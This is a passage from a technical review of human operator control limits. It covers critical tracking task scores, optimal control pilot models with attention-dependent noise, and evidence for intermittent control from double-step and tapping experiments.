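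The prediction multiplies whatever the operator sees by e^(λτ), including any error. Misjudging the line's position by 1 millimetre puts the prediction off by 2.7 millimetres when λτ is 1, 7.4 millimetres when it is 2, and 20 millimetres when it is 3. Errors in estimating the growth rate λ also matter more as λτ increases. At λτ = 3, overestimating λ by a tenth inflates the multiplier by 35 percent. A predicting operator would still lose control if λτ were large enough. The limit depends on how accurately they see and push and on how far the line can go before it is out of reach.

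### The scores people reach

A score above 1/τ would be a sign that people were using rate or prediction effectively in this task, but measured scores are lower than that. Allen and Jex call the score roughly equal to the inverse of the delay, although on the straight line in their plot, the inverse delay is about 1.5 times the score. Growth rate times delay at the moment of failure is therefore about 0.66, and someone with a delay of 0.15 seconds would score about 4.4 per second instead of the 6.7 given by 1/τ.

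The narrowing range of workable gains would be expected to cause much of the gap. At a growth rate of 4.4, the highest workable gain is 1.8 times the lowest, and the best possible phase margin is about 8 degrees. A person's gain wanders, and the remnant keeps disturbing the line. The extra low-frequency lag in the precision model reduces the margin slightly further. The growth rate also keeps rising while the operator tries to recover from each wobble, and the line can move only so far before it reaches the edge of the screen. However, the delays in the comparison came from steady tracking at much lower growth rates, and operators might be quicker when they are about to lose control. If so, the true product would be even lower than 0.66.

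Allen and Jex found a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the inverse of the delay. They seem to have pooled results from this task and a harder version with longer delays, so some of that correlation probably reflects the difference between the tasks rather than differences between people. Still, their subjects had never done such tracking before training, and the relationship was much the same as for professional pilots.

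*Control of Unstable Systems*, a 1986 review by Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, summarizes three decades of experiments as four rough limits, each given as a time constant, which is one divided by the growth rate.

| Operator and control | Time constant | Highest growth rate (per second) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 2 | 0.35 s |
| Well practised, controlling a vehicle | 0.3 s | 3.3 | 0.21 s |
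| Best case with a car steering wheel | 0.2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Best case with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 6.7 | 0.10 s |

The best score, 6.7, happens to equal the theoretical limit for a delay of 0.15 seconds, but this does not show that anyone with that delay reached the limit. By the ratio in Allen and Jex's data, an operator would need a delay of about 0.10 seconds to score 6.7. That is plausible for an exceptional operator with a stiff stick, since McRuer and Krendel's fits for an unstable element gave a delay of 0.13 seconds.

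Practice greatly affects the critical score. The best score is more than three times the beginners' score, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the person and the controls. Wheel and stick scores presumably differ partly because moving the arms and the wheel takes time, a delay that a stiff stick largely avoids.

### Elements that need lead

Most vehicles are more complex than the runaway line. In the second-order critical task, the stick acts on the line's speed, which is unstable, and the line's position is the running total of that speed. This adds another 90 degrees of lag, which the operator has to cancel with lead. Allen and Jex attribute the lower scores on this task to the extra mental processing that lead requires. They treat the first-order score as a measure of the nerves and arm muscles, and the second-order score as also measuring processing by higher centres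 in the brain.

The earlier limit gives a rough estimate of the added lag's effect. Perfect lead would cancel the lag and leave only the first-order element, so λτ would still have to be less than one, but τ would be longer. Operators with acceleration control, who need similar lead, had a fitted delay of 0.33 seconds. That delay limits the growth rate to 3.0 per second, and multiplying by the ratio of 0.66 gives an expected score of about 2.

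Allen and colleagues report that experiments on simulated and real aircraft gave similar figures. In 1961, Sadoff and colleagues put the limit for pitch control at 1.2 per second, while Taylor and Day found a limit of 2.5 per second for practised pilots controlling sideways motions. In 1962, Jex and Cromwell found a limit of 3.0 per second for pitch. Aircraft with instabilities faster than these limits need automatic stabilization.

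A third-order element adds another running total, so the operator must also respond to the acceleration of the error. The base delay for this is about 0.8 seconds, which would cap the growth rate at 1.25 per second. The expected score would be about 0.8, or a doubling time of nearly 0.9 seconds. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they may be pessimistic, because the base delay applies to slow forcing functions and an operator struggling to keep control may respond faster. Even so, someone who can hold a first-order element that doubles every 0.16 seconds may fail with a third-order one that takes several times as long to double.

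### Ninety days in a sealed chamber

Researchers can use the critical task to see whether stress or fatigue slows a person down, because each trial is short and the results are repeatable. Allen and Jex tested four young men who spent 90 days sealed in a space-station simulator. The air pressure was three-quarters of normal, with the usual amount of oxygen. Two worked days and two worked nights, mainly maintaining and monitoring the life-support equipment.

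Before the confinement, the men trained for about thirty one-hour sessions over five weeks. Their scores levelled off after about 100 trials. During the confinement, they did three first-order and five second-order trials every Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Confinement caused no significant loss of performance. Scores rose slightly over the 90 days, except for one man's scores on the second-order task. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of only about 7 percent of the mean score. One man did noticeably worse at the start of confinement than before it, then improved past his earlier level.

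All four men's scores dipped in week 9, just after a peak in week 8. Other investigators, who were tracking the crew's mood and sleep, found that good feeling rose sharply in week 8, when the men passed the midpoint of the mission. In week 9 it fell to its lowest level, hostility rose, and the men reported sleeping less. Allen and Jex considered the dip too small to matter in operation, but were interested that it showed in the scores at all.

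The dip is weak evidence about fatigue because nobody varied the men's sleep on purpose, and morale fell at the same time. The absence of an overall decline doesn't rule out a small loss, since the men kept practising for three months and continued learning could have hidden it. There was no comparable group practising outside. The investigators had also screened the men carefully for their ability to live in confinement, so the result may not extend to people who weren't screened.

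### Alcohol and a second task

Alcohol slows the corrections that the critical task depends on, so the task could serve as a sobriety test. Allen and colleagues list a 1983 project that installed it in a car to detect drunk drivers. Such a device has to separate the effect of alcohol from differences in practice. If beginners can manage a growth rate of 2 and practised operators 3.3, a practised driver could lose a third of their score to alcohol and still do better than a sober beginner. Comparing drivers with their own sober scores would solve this problem, provided the drop clearly exceeded their ordinary variation of several percent.

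Doing another task at the same time lowers a person's score on the critical task by taking attention away, so engineers use the drop to measure how hard the other task is. McRuer and Krendel describe a setup where a pilot flies a main task while stabilizing an unstable element on the side. The side task becomes more unstable as long as the pilot keeps the error on the main task small. The excess control capacity is the growth rate the pilot can sustain on the side task divided by the score with full attention. A pilot who scores 5 on the critical task alone and reaches 2 while flying has an excess capacity of 0.4. An aircraft that leaves a capacity near zero takes up nearly all the pilot's attention, even if the flying looks accurate.

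A person whose job includes navigating, talking on the radio or controlling a second axis cannot give an unstable process as much attention as they would in the critical task, so their score on that task overstates the instability they can stabilize on the job.

### From a critical score to a working limit

The critical score is the growth rate at which a person fails. Most of a one-minute trial is spent at lower growth rates, so the operator is near the limit for only a few seconds, knowing that the trial is almost over and that nothing bad will happen when the line disappears. The score does not measure how long the person could have continued at a slightly lower rate.

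For two-minute runs of steady tracking with the same four men, Allen and Jex fixed the growth rate at 2 per second for the first-order element and 1.25 per second for the second-order one, values chosen to be well below typical critical scores. At a growth rate of 2, an operator with a delay of 0.15 seconds can have a phase margin of up to 31 degrees, which leaves room for a forcing function and for changes in gain. These were trained men in a quiet task, so the two values are better read as upper limits for sustained work than as safe targets for the public.

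Slow equipment lowers the limit further. An operator who scores 5 on a good apparatus has a delay of about 0.13 seconds. If a camera link or slow display adds 0.1 seconds, the expected score falls to about 2.9, and any working limit should be lowered to match.

An operator may also be looking elsewhere, or may not know that the process has become unstable. Allen and colleagues warn that their limits are too optimistic for people who are taken by surprise. In laboratory experiments, operators typically took 0.5 to 3 seconds to detect a sudden change in how a simple machine responded, and several seconds with more complicated machines, before they could begin to adapt. At a growth rate of 2, a deviation grows about 400-fold in 3 seconds. At a rate of 4, it grows more than sevenfold in half a second, and by then full stick may no longer be enough to bring it back.

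Allen and colleagues studied one such case on a test track. When a car's rear wheels lock under braking, they can no longer resist sliding sideways, and the car's heading becomes unstable. For a typical front-wheel-drive car at 40 miles per hour, they calculated a growth rate of about 3.7 per second, so a deviation in heading doubles in under 0.2 seconds. In their model, a driver who keeps steering as before will lose control however strongly or gently they steer. To keep control, the driver has to react more to the car's rotation, stop correcting small steady errors and look further ahead, and even then the phase margin is very small.

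The drivers approached at 40 miles per hour and had to stop within 180 feet, in a lane 12 feet wide. A valve changed the balance between front and rear brakes from run to run. The drivers knew that the car would vary, but not that the test was about locked wheels. Even with the brakes set most strongly towards rear locking, only about a third ended up badly out of line, although about half had some trouble with rotation during the stop. In twelve runs the drivers steered little or not at all and the car spun. In six of those, the deviation grew at close to the calculated rate.

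Most of the drivers therefore controlled a process that was, in theory, slightly too fast even for well-practised operators. But they could ease off the brake to free the wheels, and a car slowing at 0.3 to 0.4 g stops from 40 miles per hour in five or six seconds, becoming less unstable as it slows. If the car had stayed at that speed with its rear wheels sliding, they would have had to keep making the same corrections for the whole drive.

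## Modelling the operator as a noisy estimator and controller

The pilot of a hovering aircraft must tilt the nose down to move forward. One stick controls the tilt and, through it, the position, and the pilot has to watch both. The crossover model describes a single loop, so an analyst who applies it here has to guess how the pilot connects tilt and position. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, thought such guesses took a good deal of artistry. Wierenga (1968), in *The Human Operator as an Optimal Filter and Optimal Controller*, objected that engineers handled tasks with several axes only by extrapolating from tasks with one. The crossover model also has no term for attention, which matters when an operator watches several displays.

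David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, developed the optimal control model for such cases. The analyst describes the machine, the task and the operator's limitations, then calculates the best control possible with those limitations. The central assumption is that a trained, motivated person comes close to this optimum.

### Delayed and noisy observation

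The model describes the machine by its state, a list of quantities that is enough to calculate how it will move next. For the hovering aircraft, these are the gust, the forward speed, the position, the pitch angle and the pitch rate. They change according to:

ẋ = Ax + bu + w

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the stick position and w the random disturbance. The matrix A describes how the machine behaves on its own, and b describes the effect of the stick.

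Displays show some of these quantities. The model assumes that the operator also sees how fast each displayed quantity is changing, but not its acceleration or its running total. A single error display therefore provides two observations, the error and its rate. Each observation y arrives after a delay τ, with random noise v added:

perceived value at time t = y(t − τ) + v(t − τ)

The noise is larger when the displayed quantity moves more. Its strength V is:

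V = πρ × (mean square of y)

The constant ρ is the observation noise ratio, which averages about 0.01 (−20 decibels) for someone looking straight at a display. At that ratio, each band of frequencies 1 radian per second wide contains noise power equal to a hundredth of the signal's mean square, so a band 10 radians per second wide contains a tenth.

### The Kalman filter and the predictor

The model represents the operator's perception as a Kalman filter, the kind of algorithm Mulder and colleagues used to track an operator's changing gains. The filter runs a copy of the machine's equations to calculate what the display should show. When the reading differs, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. This step is smaller when the readings are noisier and larger when disturbances are strong, because those disturbances quickly make the calculated value out of date.

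Take a needle that wanders at random and tends to return to zero at a rate a. For an operator who only watches it, the filter is:

rate of change of estimate = −a × estimate + K × (reading − estimate)

K = P/V

0 = −2aP + W − P²/V

P is the mean squared error of the estimate and W is the strength of the disturbance. In the last equation, the needle's tendency to return reduces the error, the disturbance adds to it, and the readings remove some of it. For a machine with several state variables, the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

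0 = AP + PAᵀ + W − PCᵀV⁻¹CP

The matrix C picks out the displayed quantities.

This estimate describes the machine as it was τ seconds ago. A predictor brings it up to date, using the machine's equations and the stick movements made since then. It cannot allow for disturbances that arrived during the delay. For the needle, the mean squared error of the up-to-date estimate is:

P × e^(−2aτ) + W × (1 − e^(−2aτ)) / 2a

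### From the estimate to the stick

The operator's aims enter through a cost function, which the controller makes as small as possible:

cost = average of (q₁y₁² + q₂y₂² + … + ru² + gu̇²)

The weights q, r and g set how much each displayed quantity, the stick's position and its speed u̇ count, respectively. In simple tracking tasks, the experimenters asked people to minimise the mean squared error, so Kleinman and Baron gave the error a weight of 1 and left out the error rate and the stick position. They always kept a small weight on stick speed, because trained pilots rarely make rapid movements and muscles limit how fast anyone can move.

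Optimal control theory converts these weights into a gain l for each state variable, which multiplies its estimate x̂:

τN × u̇ + u = −(l₁x̂₁ + l₂x̂₂ + …) + motor noise

The weight on stick speed produces the neuromotor lag τN, which makes the hand respond gradually. A smaller weight gives a shorter lag, which reduces the error but requires more stick movement. Analysts usually choose the weight that gives a lag of about 0.1 seconds, similar to measured muscle lags.

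Motor noise represents inaccuracy in carrying out a movement. Without it, the filter would have an exact record of the stick's position. Under acceleration control, it could add up that record to get the exact speed the stick had produced, which no one could do by feel.

| Limitation | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Delay τ | 0.15 to 0.25 s |
| Neuromotor lag τN | about 0.1 s |
| Observation noise ratio | 0.01 (−20 dB) |
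| Motor noise ratio | 0.003 (−25 dB) |

As in the precision model, the delay does not include the muscle lag.

The noise and the size of the error depend on each other, so an analyst has to guess the noise, calculate the error and repeat until the two agree. This mutual dependence also means that the gains are not guaranteed to be strictly optimal, and Kleinman and Baron treat them as a reasonable approximation.

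### How divided attention adds noise

If an operator gives a task only a fraction f of their attention, the model divides the observation noise ratio for that task by f, so halving the attention doubles the noise. The fractions add up to one, which means that attending more to one task makes observations of the others noisier. When the operator looks back and forth between instruments, f is roughly the share of time spent on each.

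Suppose the needle wanders with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres and a return rate of 0.5 per second, and the operator's delay is 0.2 seconds. W is then 100 and, with full attention, V is 3.14. The equations give these errors:

| Share of attention | Filter gain K (per second) | Rms error about the needle 0.2 s ago | Rms error about the needle now |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2 | 4.0 mm | 5.6 mm |
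| Half | 3.5 | 4.7 mm | 6.0 mm |
| A quarter | 2.4 | 5.5 mm | 6.5 mm |
| A tenth | 1.4 | 6.5 mm | 7.3 mm |

Halving the attention doubles the noise but raises the error in the estimate of the needle's present position by only 7 percent. The increase is small partly because the filter gives less weight to noisier readings and more to what it has already calculated. Much of the error also comes from the delay, which would leave an error of 4.3 millimetres even if the readings were perfect.

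Unstable processes are less forgiving. Suppose a deviation grows at a rate λ, nothing else disturbs it, and the operator sees only its position. The filter's mean squared error then settles at 2λV, and the delay multiplies this by e^(2λτ). The operator cannot correct a deviation that is missing from the estimate, so the deviation's mean square must be at least as large as that of the estimation error. Since V is proportional to the deviation's mean square, control is possible only if:

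share of attention ≥ 2πρλ × e^(2λτ)

With a noise ratio of 0.01 and a delay of 0.15 seconds, the operator needs at least 23 percent of their attention at a growth rate of 2 per second, 46 percent at 3 and 83 percent at 4. Above 4.3 per second, even full attention is not enough. This limit is close to the score of 4.4 expected from Allen and Jex's data for someone with this delay. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out rate information, muscle lag and motor noise. The limit is also sensitive to the noise ratio, and would rise to 7.2 with a quarter of the usual noise.

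Kleinman and Baron define the workload of a task as the smallest share of attention that gives satisfactory performance. Predictions of this share had agreed well with published pilot ratings, but Kleinman and Baron wanted more experiments before relying on the connection between the two.

### Tests on four simple elements

The first tests used compensatory tracking. For each controlled element, Kleinman and Baron compared the model's predictions with the average results of three or four people.

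| Controlled element | People | Delay | Neuromotor lag | Observation noise | Motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 3 | 0.15 s | 0.1 s | −20 dB | −25 dB |
| Velocity control | 4 | 0.15 s | 0.08 s | −20 dB | −25 dB |
| Acceleration control | 3 | 0.21 s | 0.1 s | −20 dB | −25 dB |
| Unstable, growth rate 1 per second | 4 | 0.2 s | 0.09 s | −26 dB | −30 dB |

For velocity control, the predicted mean squares of the error, the error rate and the stick movement were within 10 percent of the measured ones. The crossover frequency was 4.8 radians per second, almost the same as in McRuer and Krendel's data. The predicted mean squares for position and acceleration control were similarly close. The model also reproduced the shape of the describing function and of the remnant, which the crossover model does not predict.

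Kleinman and Baron partly fitted these values to the data. They shortened the lag for velocity control from 0.1 to 0.08 seconds because it matched the data slightly better, and they used a longer delay for acceleration control. For the unstable element, the same kind as in the second-order critical task, they chose all the values to match the measurements.

The model best matched the results for the unstable element with only a quarter of the usual observation noise. Kleinman and Baron suggest that people concentrated harder because it improved their performance. In the model, reducing the noise on the error rate to a quarter nearly halves the mean squared error for this element, a much larger benefit than for the stable ones. But if people can concentrate harder when it helps, "full attention" in an easy task is not full, and the attention available is not a fixed amount to be shared out.

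The model also predicts crossover regression without a special rule. Under acceleration control, the predicted crossover frequency fell steadily from 3.2 to 2.2 radians per second as the forcing function became faster. The crossover frequency of Jackson's subjects also fell steadily, but by a larger amount.

Another test limited the stick's output under velocity control. With limits of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 volts, the predicted mean squared error was roughly three, five and eight times its value with an unlimited stick. The few experimental points were close to these predictions. A small loss of control authority can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, even when the machine is stable.

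### Predicting a hovering task

The harder test used flight simulator results from Vinje and Miller, who had asked pilots to hold a vertical take-off aircraft in place in turbulent air while a single display showed position and pitch angle. Kleinman and Baron predicted one pilot's results using a delay of 0.15 seconds, a lag of about 0.1 seconds and the usual noise ratios.

They still had to choose the cost weights. The pilot's instructions mentioned only position, but pilots also avoid pitching the aircraft about. Kleinman and Baron added a weight of 400 on the squared pitch rate, which they based on this pilot's scores in the standard version of the aircraft. For that version, the root mean square values were:

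| | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 1.16 ft | 1.08 ft |
| Forward speed | 0.79 ft/s | 0.82 ft/s |
| Pitch angle | 0.032 rad | 0.036 rad |
| Pitch rate | 0.050 rad/s | 0.055 rad/s |
| Stick movement | 0.59 in | 0.63 in |

All five predictions are within 13 percent, but the choice of weight makes this a weak test. The other versions of the aircraft provide a better test, because Kleinman and Baron changed its damping, drag and response to speed while keeping the model of the pilot the same. Most predictions remained close, and with the strongest damping, every predicted score was within one standard deviation of the measured average.

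The model fitted three versions of the aircraft less well. With the weakest damping, its predictions were all too high, by up to 25 percent, so the pilot did better than the supposed optimum. Halving the observation noise brought the predictions within 10 percent. With the highest drag, the model predicted a position error of 2.10 feet, while the pilot's was 2.88. Raising the pitch-rate weight to 1,000 increased the prediction to 2.52. In the third version, changes in speed did not pitch the aircraft, and Kleinman and Baron thought they had set the motor noise too low.

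Pilots gave poor ratings to the weakly damped and high-drag versions, so they may indeed have been working harder or flying with different priorities. But Kleinman and Baron made these corrections after seeing the results, so the improved fits do not count as successful predictions. Vinje and Miller had not measured describing functions, so the comparison tested how well the model predicted performance, and only indirectly how the pilot achieved it.

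### Too many free parameters

Mulder and colleagues find optimal control models intellectually appealing but argue that they have too many parameters to validate experimentally. Different combinations of delay, lag, noise and weights can produce almost the same stick movements, so a good fit does not show that the parameter values are right.

In Kleinman and Baron's calculations, reducing the noise on the error rate changes the describing function in much the same way as shortening the neuromotor lag. Under acceleration control, they could vary the noise on the error itself from −10 to −30 decibels, a factor of 100, with little or no effect on any prediction, so a tracking experiment of this kind cannot measure that noise. Recording the remnant as well as the describing function helps to separate some of the other parameters, but the modeller can also adjust the weights.

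The operator's limitations stay nearly constant from task to task. The delays in the four simple tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds and the lags from 0.08 to about 0.1 seconds, and similar values worked for hovering. An analyst can therefore fix these values in advance and make testable predictions, even if no single experiment could identify all of them.

This reply is convincing for ordinary tasks. It is weaker for difficult ones, where the noise ratio had to change, and it does not apply to the cost weights, which depend on what the operator is trying to do. It also doesn't show that people have anything like a Kalman filter in their heads. An accurate prediction of tracking error supports using the model to calculate performance, but other mechanisms could produce the same performance.

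### Optimal feedback control of movement

*Modified optimal control pilot model for computer-aided design and analysis* later adapted the pilot model to standard design software, keeping the Kalman filter, the penalty on stick speed and the treatment of attention.

In the early 2000s, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan applied the same kind of mathematics to bodily movement. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* calls Todorov's work a major breakthrough. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains that a hand can reach a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, yet people's movements are remarkably alike. Todorov's work addresses this problem with a cost function, which can pick out one path. The cost function also implies that people should leave a deviation alone if correcting it would take effort without helping the task.

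These models usually include noise that grows with the size of each command or signal. Kleinman and Baron also scaled their noise with the signal, but they used the signal's average over a whole run. The newer models' delays are also often shorter. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback in the Human Control* uses a delay of 0.05 seconds, a third of Kleinman and Baron's shortest. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the sense of limb position is faster than vision. In *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, Berret and Jean (2026) put the delays at about 0.05 seconds for limb position and more than 0.1 seconds for vision.

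Optimal feedback also depends on an accurate internal model of the machine. In the simulations of *A bicycle can be balanced by stochastic optimal feedback control*, the controller could keep the bicycle upright only with accurate estimates of its speed. A bicycle handles differently at different speeds, so an error in the speed estimate makes the filter use the wrong equations.

Berret and Jean consider the linear model that dominates movement research too limited, partly because muscles are not linear. They simulated a person using two opposing muscles to hold a forearm upright in an unstable position for five seconds. As the sensory delays grew, the best strategy was to tense both muscles more and rely less on feedback. This stiffens the joint, so it resists a disturbance before any correction could arrive. But a stiff arm does not steady an aircraft or a dot on a screen in this way, so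 the operator of a remote machine still depends on delayed feedback.

### Choosing between the two models

The crossover model has only two parameters to estimate, so it is the better choice when one person gives full attention to one displayed error and corrects it with one control.

The optimal control model is worth the extra work when the answer depends on several displays, several axes or divided attention. The analyst should fix the delay, lag and noise ratios at published values and choose the cost weights before seeing the results. It is then worth repeating the calculation with other plausible weights and noise ratios. If the operator keeps control only for a narrow range of them, the analyst needs to test the process with people before concluding that it is controllable. The same applies if the machine may change suddenly, because this model, too, assumes that the operator has already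 adapted.

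## How many corrections a person can make each second

The crossover model and the optimal control model both describe an operator who adjusts the stick continuously. Craik proposed that people instead make separate corrections and cannot change one once it has started. If he was right, an operator has a maximum number of corrections per second as well as a delay.

### The late second response

The main evidence comes from double-step experiments. A target jumps to one side and the person moves to follow it, then the target jumps again. The person responds equally quickly to both jumps if they are far apart in time, but responds late to the second if it closely follows the first. Psychologists call this effect the psychological refractory period. The refractory duration is the longest gap between jumps at which the second response is still late.

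Craik and Margaret Vince demonstrated the effect in tracking in the 1940s. Vince put the extra delay at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and the two concluded that people make two or three corrections a second, according to *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* (van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues, 2013). Craik believed that this was also true of ordinary tracking, which he thought looks smooth because people can usually predict what they will have to do.

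The usual explanation is the single-channel hypothesis, which holds that a person can plan only one response at a time, although seeing a target and moving a hand can overlap with other activity. Suppose planning takes 0.3 seconds and the second jump comes 0.1 seconds after the first. The second response then has to wait 0.2 seconds. Shortening the gap between jumps by 0.05 seconds should lengthen the wait by the same amount.

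### Thirteen people and a jumping target

For sixty years, nobody had measured refractory durations in sustained control, where the operator has to keep steering between jumps. These durations are hard to measure because the stick is always moving, so a new response has no visible start. Van de Kamp and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the stick's movement from the target's. They then shifted each jump separately in time until the model's prediction best matched the stick's movement. The shift gave the delay of the response to that jump.

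Thirteen people aged 22 to 34 used a joystick to keep one dot level with another that jumped left or right. They controlled their dot's position, its velocity or its acceleration, and in a fourth condition the acceleration of an unstable dot. The gaps between paired jumps ranged from 0.05 to 4 seconds. Neither the timing nor the direction was predictable. When the second jump reversed the first, the results were:

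| Controlled element | Average delay, first jump | Average delay, second jump | Refractory duration | Largest extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | 0.18 s | 0.23 s | 0.25 s | 0.16 s |
| Velocity control | 0.23 s | 0.31 s | 0.35 s | 0.20 s |
| Acceleration control, stable | 0.29 s | 0.39 s | 0.55 s | 0.26 s |
| Acceleration control, unstable | 0.27 s | 0.40 s | 0.55 s | 0.26 s |

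The largest extra delay is an extrapolation to a gap of zero. Under the strict single-channel hypothesis, it should equal the refractory duration, but it is smaller in every row. Van de Kamp and colleagues therefore treat the two columns as lower and upper estimates of that duration. Under acceleration control, the estimates range from about a quarter of a second to just over half a second. The upper estimates are coarse because the experiment used only eight gaps for each type of control, with none between 0.35 and 0.5 seconds for velocity control.

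When both jumps went the same way, the second response was late by less than 0.1 seconds under position control, and not measurably late under velocity or acceleration control. The researchers suggest that an operator can extend a movement already in progress without a new plan, but needs one to reverse it. They could not rule out that their method had missed a smaller effect. The result supports a limit on how often people can change direction, rather than on every adjustment of the stick.

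Instability did not change the refractory duration, even though a late correction leads to a larger error when the dot is unstable. But the dot was only mildly unstable, with a deviation that doubled every 0.64 seconds, so the experiment did not show what people do close to the limit of control.

The effect also appears when people move their whole bodies. In *Interfacing sensory input with motor output*, van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013) had eight people follow a jumping target by swaying, with a marker on the head controlling the dot. The interval was again around half a second.

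### Control by tapping

If people normally correct in separate steps, forcing them to do so should hardly worsen their control. Loram, Gollee and colleagues tested this in *Human control of an inverted pendulum* (2011) with eleven adults, who used a joystick to control an unstable dot that toppled about as fast as a standing person would. They kept hold of the joystick in some trials and could only tap it gently in others. When tapping, they couldn't respond to what they saw until the next tap.

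Tapping the joystick worked slightly better than holding it. When tapping, people kept the dot stiller and closer to the centre, responded with a shorter delay, and coped better when the joystick's sensitivity changed unexpectedly. They could keep control with a median of 0.8 taps a second, but when they tried to be accurate, the most common rate was two a second.

*Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?*, a 2014 review by Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues, describes a second clue from the same experiment. Whether people tapped or held on, their stick movements had no consistent relation to the disturbance above 1 or 2 cycles per second. Following a sway requires at least two samples per cycle, so someone who samples two to four times a second could follow nothing faster than 1 to 2 cycles per second. That limit, about 6 to 13 radians per second, is somewhat above the crossover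 frequencies of 3 to 5 radians per second that McRuer and Krendel measured, so the two sets of measurements are compatible.

People can control this dot by tapping, so continuous control is unnecessary. People who hold the stick may still be controlling it continuously, since a continuous controller with a delay and a sluggish response would also fail to follow fast disturbances. People can also tap faster than twice a second. In four trials, they mostly tapped four or five times a second.

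### Intermittent control as an algorithm

Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram (2014), in *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine*, turn Craik's idea into a model that can steer a simulated machine. They keep the estimator and predictor of the continuous, Kalman-type controller, but let it revise its commands only at certain moments:

1. Observe the display continuously and estimate the machine's present state.
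2. Compare this estimate with the state that the current plan predicted.
3. If the two differ by more than a threshold, and a minimum interval has passed since the last plan, make a new plan from the latest estimate.
4. Carry out the plan open loop, which means without changing it in response to what happens, and go back to step 1.

Each plan is a whole trajectory of stick movement. An ordinary digital controller holds its output constant between samples, but a controller following a plan keeps moving the stick exactly as a continuous controller would if nothing unexpected happened. The movement can therefore look smooth.

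Suppose the minimum interval is 0.35 seconds and the threshold is 2 millimetres. An operator starts a plan, and 0.1 seconds later an unexpected push knocks the dot 5 millimetres off its predicted path. The error is large enough to trigger a new plan, but the operator has to wait another 0.25 seconds to make one, a delay called the refractory effect. A push of 1 millimetre would not trigger a new plan unless later pushes added to it.

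When disturbances are weak, errors take varying times to reach the threshold, so the operator corrects irregularly. When disturbances are strong, the error has always passed the threshold by the time the minimum interval ends, so the operator corrects at a steady rate. The recent model in *Stochastic Description of Dynamical Traps in Human Control* has no sharp threshold, and a larger perceived deviation only makes the operator more likely to switch from waiting to acting.

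### Noise or irregular sampling

In continuous models, the remnant, the part of the stick movement that the describing function leaves out, comes mainly from noise. Intermittent control could also produce it. Someone who sampled the display at regular intervals would produce stick movements at frequencies that the forcing function did not contain. With two samples a second and a sway of 0.3 cycles per second, the extra movements would appear at 1.7 and 2.3 cycles per second, and again around each higher multiple of the sampling rate. They would appear as sharp lines on a graph of the remnant's power against frequency.

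McRuer and Krendel saw no such lines in the spectrum of the remnant, and Levison and colleagues had found in 1969 that the remnant varied smoothly with frequency. This is good evidence that the operator does not sample at a fixed rate, and for decades it favoured models of continuous control with added noise.

Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo-manual tracking*, reply that lines would appear only if the sampling were regular. When errors trigger the samples, the intervals vary and the lines spread into a smooth spectrum. To test whether this could explain real remnant, they had twelve adults control a dot against a disturbance made of 100 sine waves. They then fitted a continuous linear controller without noise, the same controller with added noise, and an intermittent controller without noise. The first three data columns give each model's power as a share of the power in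 the real stick movements.

| Task | Linear | Linear with noise | Intermittent | Typical interval between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity control, stay near the centre | 48% | 97% | 77% | 0.30–0.35 s |
| Unstable acceleration control, stay near the centre | 36% | 99% | 85% | 0.55–0.60 s |
| The same, keep the dot still anywhere | 35% | 98% | 88% | 0.8–1.0 s |
| The same, wait as long as possible before acting | 8% | 95% | 88% | 1.8–2.2 s |

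Irregular sampling can produce most of the remnant without any noise. The sampling intervals for the two tasks that required staying near the centre agree with the refractory durations from the double-step experiment, which used a different method.

The percentages make the intermittent model look slightly too good, because they compare amounts of power rather than how well the spectra match. By the researchers' measure of mismatch, adding noise reduced the linear model's error by a factor of 7 to 16, and irregular sampling reduced it by a factor of 3 to 10. But the noise model had 100 adjustable values, one for each frequency between the sine waves, so a close fit was inevitable. The intermittent model used three values to set its sampling, although the researchers also retuned its controller to fit the full spectrum.

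A stronger argument is that ordinary sensory or muscular noise should not depend on what someone is trying to do. Levison and colleagues had found, as expected for such noise, that remnant noise kept the same proportion to the signal from task to task. But Gollee and colleagues had to change both its strength and its spectrum when only the instructions changed. Asking people to keep the dot still instead of centered quadrupled the noise at the lowest frequencies.

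People told to wait before acting will act intermittently, so that condition is weak evidence about normal tracking. The comparison between staying central and keeping still is fairer. Even in that comparison, a person might vary their gain from moment to moment, which would also produce remnant. Gollee and colleagues accept that "noise" in the older models was always a catch-all that could include irregular sampling.

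Their account also predicts that the missing lines will eventually appear as the disturbance increases, because strong disturbances would make sampling regular. They did not test this. Levison and colleagues had found that the remnant, measured relative to the signal, did not depend on the size of the disturbance. If that held for very large disturbances, it would count against the intermittent model.

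### What separates the two accounts

Ordinary frequency-response measurements cannot show whether a person controls continuously or intermittently. Gollee, Mamma and colleagues fitted a predictive continuous control model and an intermittent control model to data from people balancing an unstable load, and the two models fitted equally well.

Paired jumps do separate them. A linear controller with a fixed delay responds to two jumps with the sum of its responses to each alone, so its second response always begins after the same delay. Loram, Van De Kamp and colleagues (2012) developed the paired-step method for this reason in *Identification of intermittent control in man and machine*. The late responses of the thirteen people are inconsistent with every such controller, however much noise is added. A nonlinear continuous controller could still explain them. *What is the contribution of voluntary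 and reflex processes to sensorimotor control*, a 2022 study of balance, again found a stronger effect for reversals, and its discussion suggests that people may need extra time to stop one group of muscles and select another.

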